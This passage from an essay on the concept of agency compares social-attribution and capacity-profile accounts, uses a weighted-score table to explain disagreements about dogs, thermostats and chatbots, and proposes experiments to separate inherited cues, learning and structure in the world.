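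Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency is something people attribute to each other and to things in social situations, not a property that a system has more or less of. They also suspect that companies have an interest in calling their products agents, because people may then blame the product for what it does. If they are right, the label should spread with advertising, even when users learn nothing new about what the product can do.

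Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a property of the system instead. They describe it as a profile of seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room both score low on this profile. A grain of sand in a current has none of these capacities, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

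Such a profile suggests why people agree about dogs and disagree about chatbots. Chai and Railton do not combine the capacities into a single score, but suppose an observer does, with a weight w for each capacity c:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₇c₇

If no weight is negative, a dog never scores below a stone, because the dog has at least as much of every capacity as the stone. Observers can therefore use very different weights without ever finding out that their weights differ. The next table uses invented numbers for two capacities, planning and independence. Ann gives planning a weight of 0.7 and independence 0.3, Ben does the reverse, and both call anything that scores above 0.5 an agent.

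| System | Planning | Independence | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Chatbot | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Ann and Ben agree about the dog and the stone, but only Ann calls the chatbot an agent. They had always given different weights to the capacities that make something an agent, but the difference only showed when they judged a system with an unusual combination of them. These capacities tend to occur together in animals, and Chai and Railton argue that agency and intelligence evolved together. Engineers can build either one without much of the other, and people still set most of the goals of current AI systems.

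Knowing the mechanism also matters less for a chatbot than for a thermostat. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without attributing goals to it. But someone who knows that a chatbot works by predicting the next piece of text still can't calculate its answers by hand, and may predict them better by asking what it is trying to do. On Dennett's view, experts should therefore often treat chatbots as agents, as chess players do with chess programs. An expert who makes the same predictions as everyone else but won't call a chatbot an agent must have a different concept of an agent, perhaps one that requires an agent to have feelings or its own goals.

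### Where the disagreements fall

If people's judgements about agency came entirely from social learning, we would expect some communities to treat dogs as mere mechanisms and ordinary stones as agents. The cross-cultural studies describe none. People disagree more about thermostats, where mentioning goals adds little to a mechanical description, and about chatbots, which combine capacities in an unfamiliar way. This pattern suggests that people agree about the clearest cases mainly because of structure in the world.

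Inherited cognition better explains why people all mistake moving cardboard triangles for agents. It also explains why newly hatched chicks prefer lifelike motion before they have had time to learn any pattern. But the chicks probably inherited this preference because animals move in distinctive ways.

### Links in one chain

Biologists avoid some needless arguments by separating immediate causes from evolutionary ones, a distinction that Ernst Mayr made famous in 1961. For example, an immediate cause of a chick approaching a blob that changes speed is that certain cells in its brain respond to the change. An evolutionary cause is that chicks with this response were more likely to find their mothers and survive. Both explanations can be true, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

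The explanations of agreement fit together in the same way. Ancestors who noticed the patterns of behaviour that we summarise as goals avoided more predators and caught more prey, so their descendants inherited a readiness to notice these patterns. A child with this readiness learns from what she sees, and adults teach her what to call it.

Even a small advantage is enough for selection to do its part. Suppose that individuals with a slightly better detector leave 1% more offspring. In a simple model, the ratio of better to worse detectors in the population is multiplied by 1.01 every generation. To go from one individual in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000, the better detector needs about

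2 ln(999) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations

which is short by evolutionary standards. (The model leaves out chance, which eliminates many useful mutations while they are still rare.)

Selection favours whatever helps an animal survive, even if it relies on crude cues and causes some false alarms that do little harm. We should therefore expect inherited cognition to match the structure of behaviour only roughly, and experiments can separate the two where they differ.

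### Experiments that would separate them

Several experiments could still show which link does most of the work:

- Let people bet on where two kinds of shape will end up. One kind swerves and speeds up like an animal but goes nowhere in particular. The other glides smoothly, yet always finds its way round obstacles to the same target. After many rounds, ask which ones are agents. If inherited cues matter most, people should keep choosing the swerving shapes. If evidence or structure matters most, they should switch to the gliding ones.
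- Raise chicks among objects that start moving by themselves but never lead to food or warmth, while objects that something else pushes do. If the preference for self-starting objects survives, inheritance is doing more than evidence. If it fades, the bias is only a starting point.
- Train a program on recordings of animals, machines and falling objects, with no human labels or descriptions and no built-in planner. Then move an obstacle and see whether the program expects an animal to change its path but keep its destination. If its internal variables separate goals from everything else, much as a natural latent would, that would be strong evidence for structure in the world.
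- Plant labels in large groups, as Guilbeault and colleagues did with "sumo", but use dogs, thermostats and chatbots instead of abstract shapes. Social learning alone would let a determined minority change the label for any of them. If the label for dogs resists and the one for thermostats gives way, social learning mainly settles the borderline cases.
- Give people the same AI system with either fluent or clipped language, and explain to half of each group how it works. Ask everyone both what it will do next and whether it is an agent. If the explanation changes the label but leaves the forecasts alone, people are disagreeing about what an agent is. If fluent language changes the label and makes the forecasts worse, it is acting as a misleading cue, like the movement of the triangles.

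The experiment with the unlabelled recordings would probably be the most informative, because the program would share neither our ancestors nor our words. The engineers would still have to choose what to record and what the program should predict, so they would need to repeat the experiment with different choices to make sure those choices hadn't determined the result.
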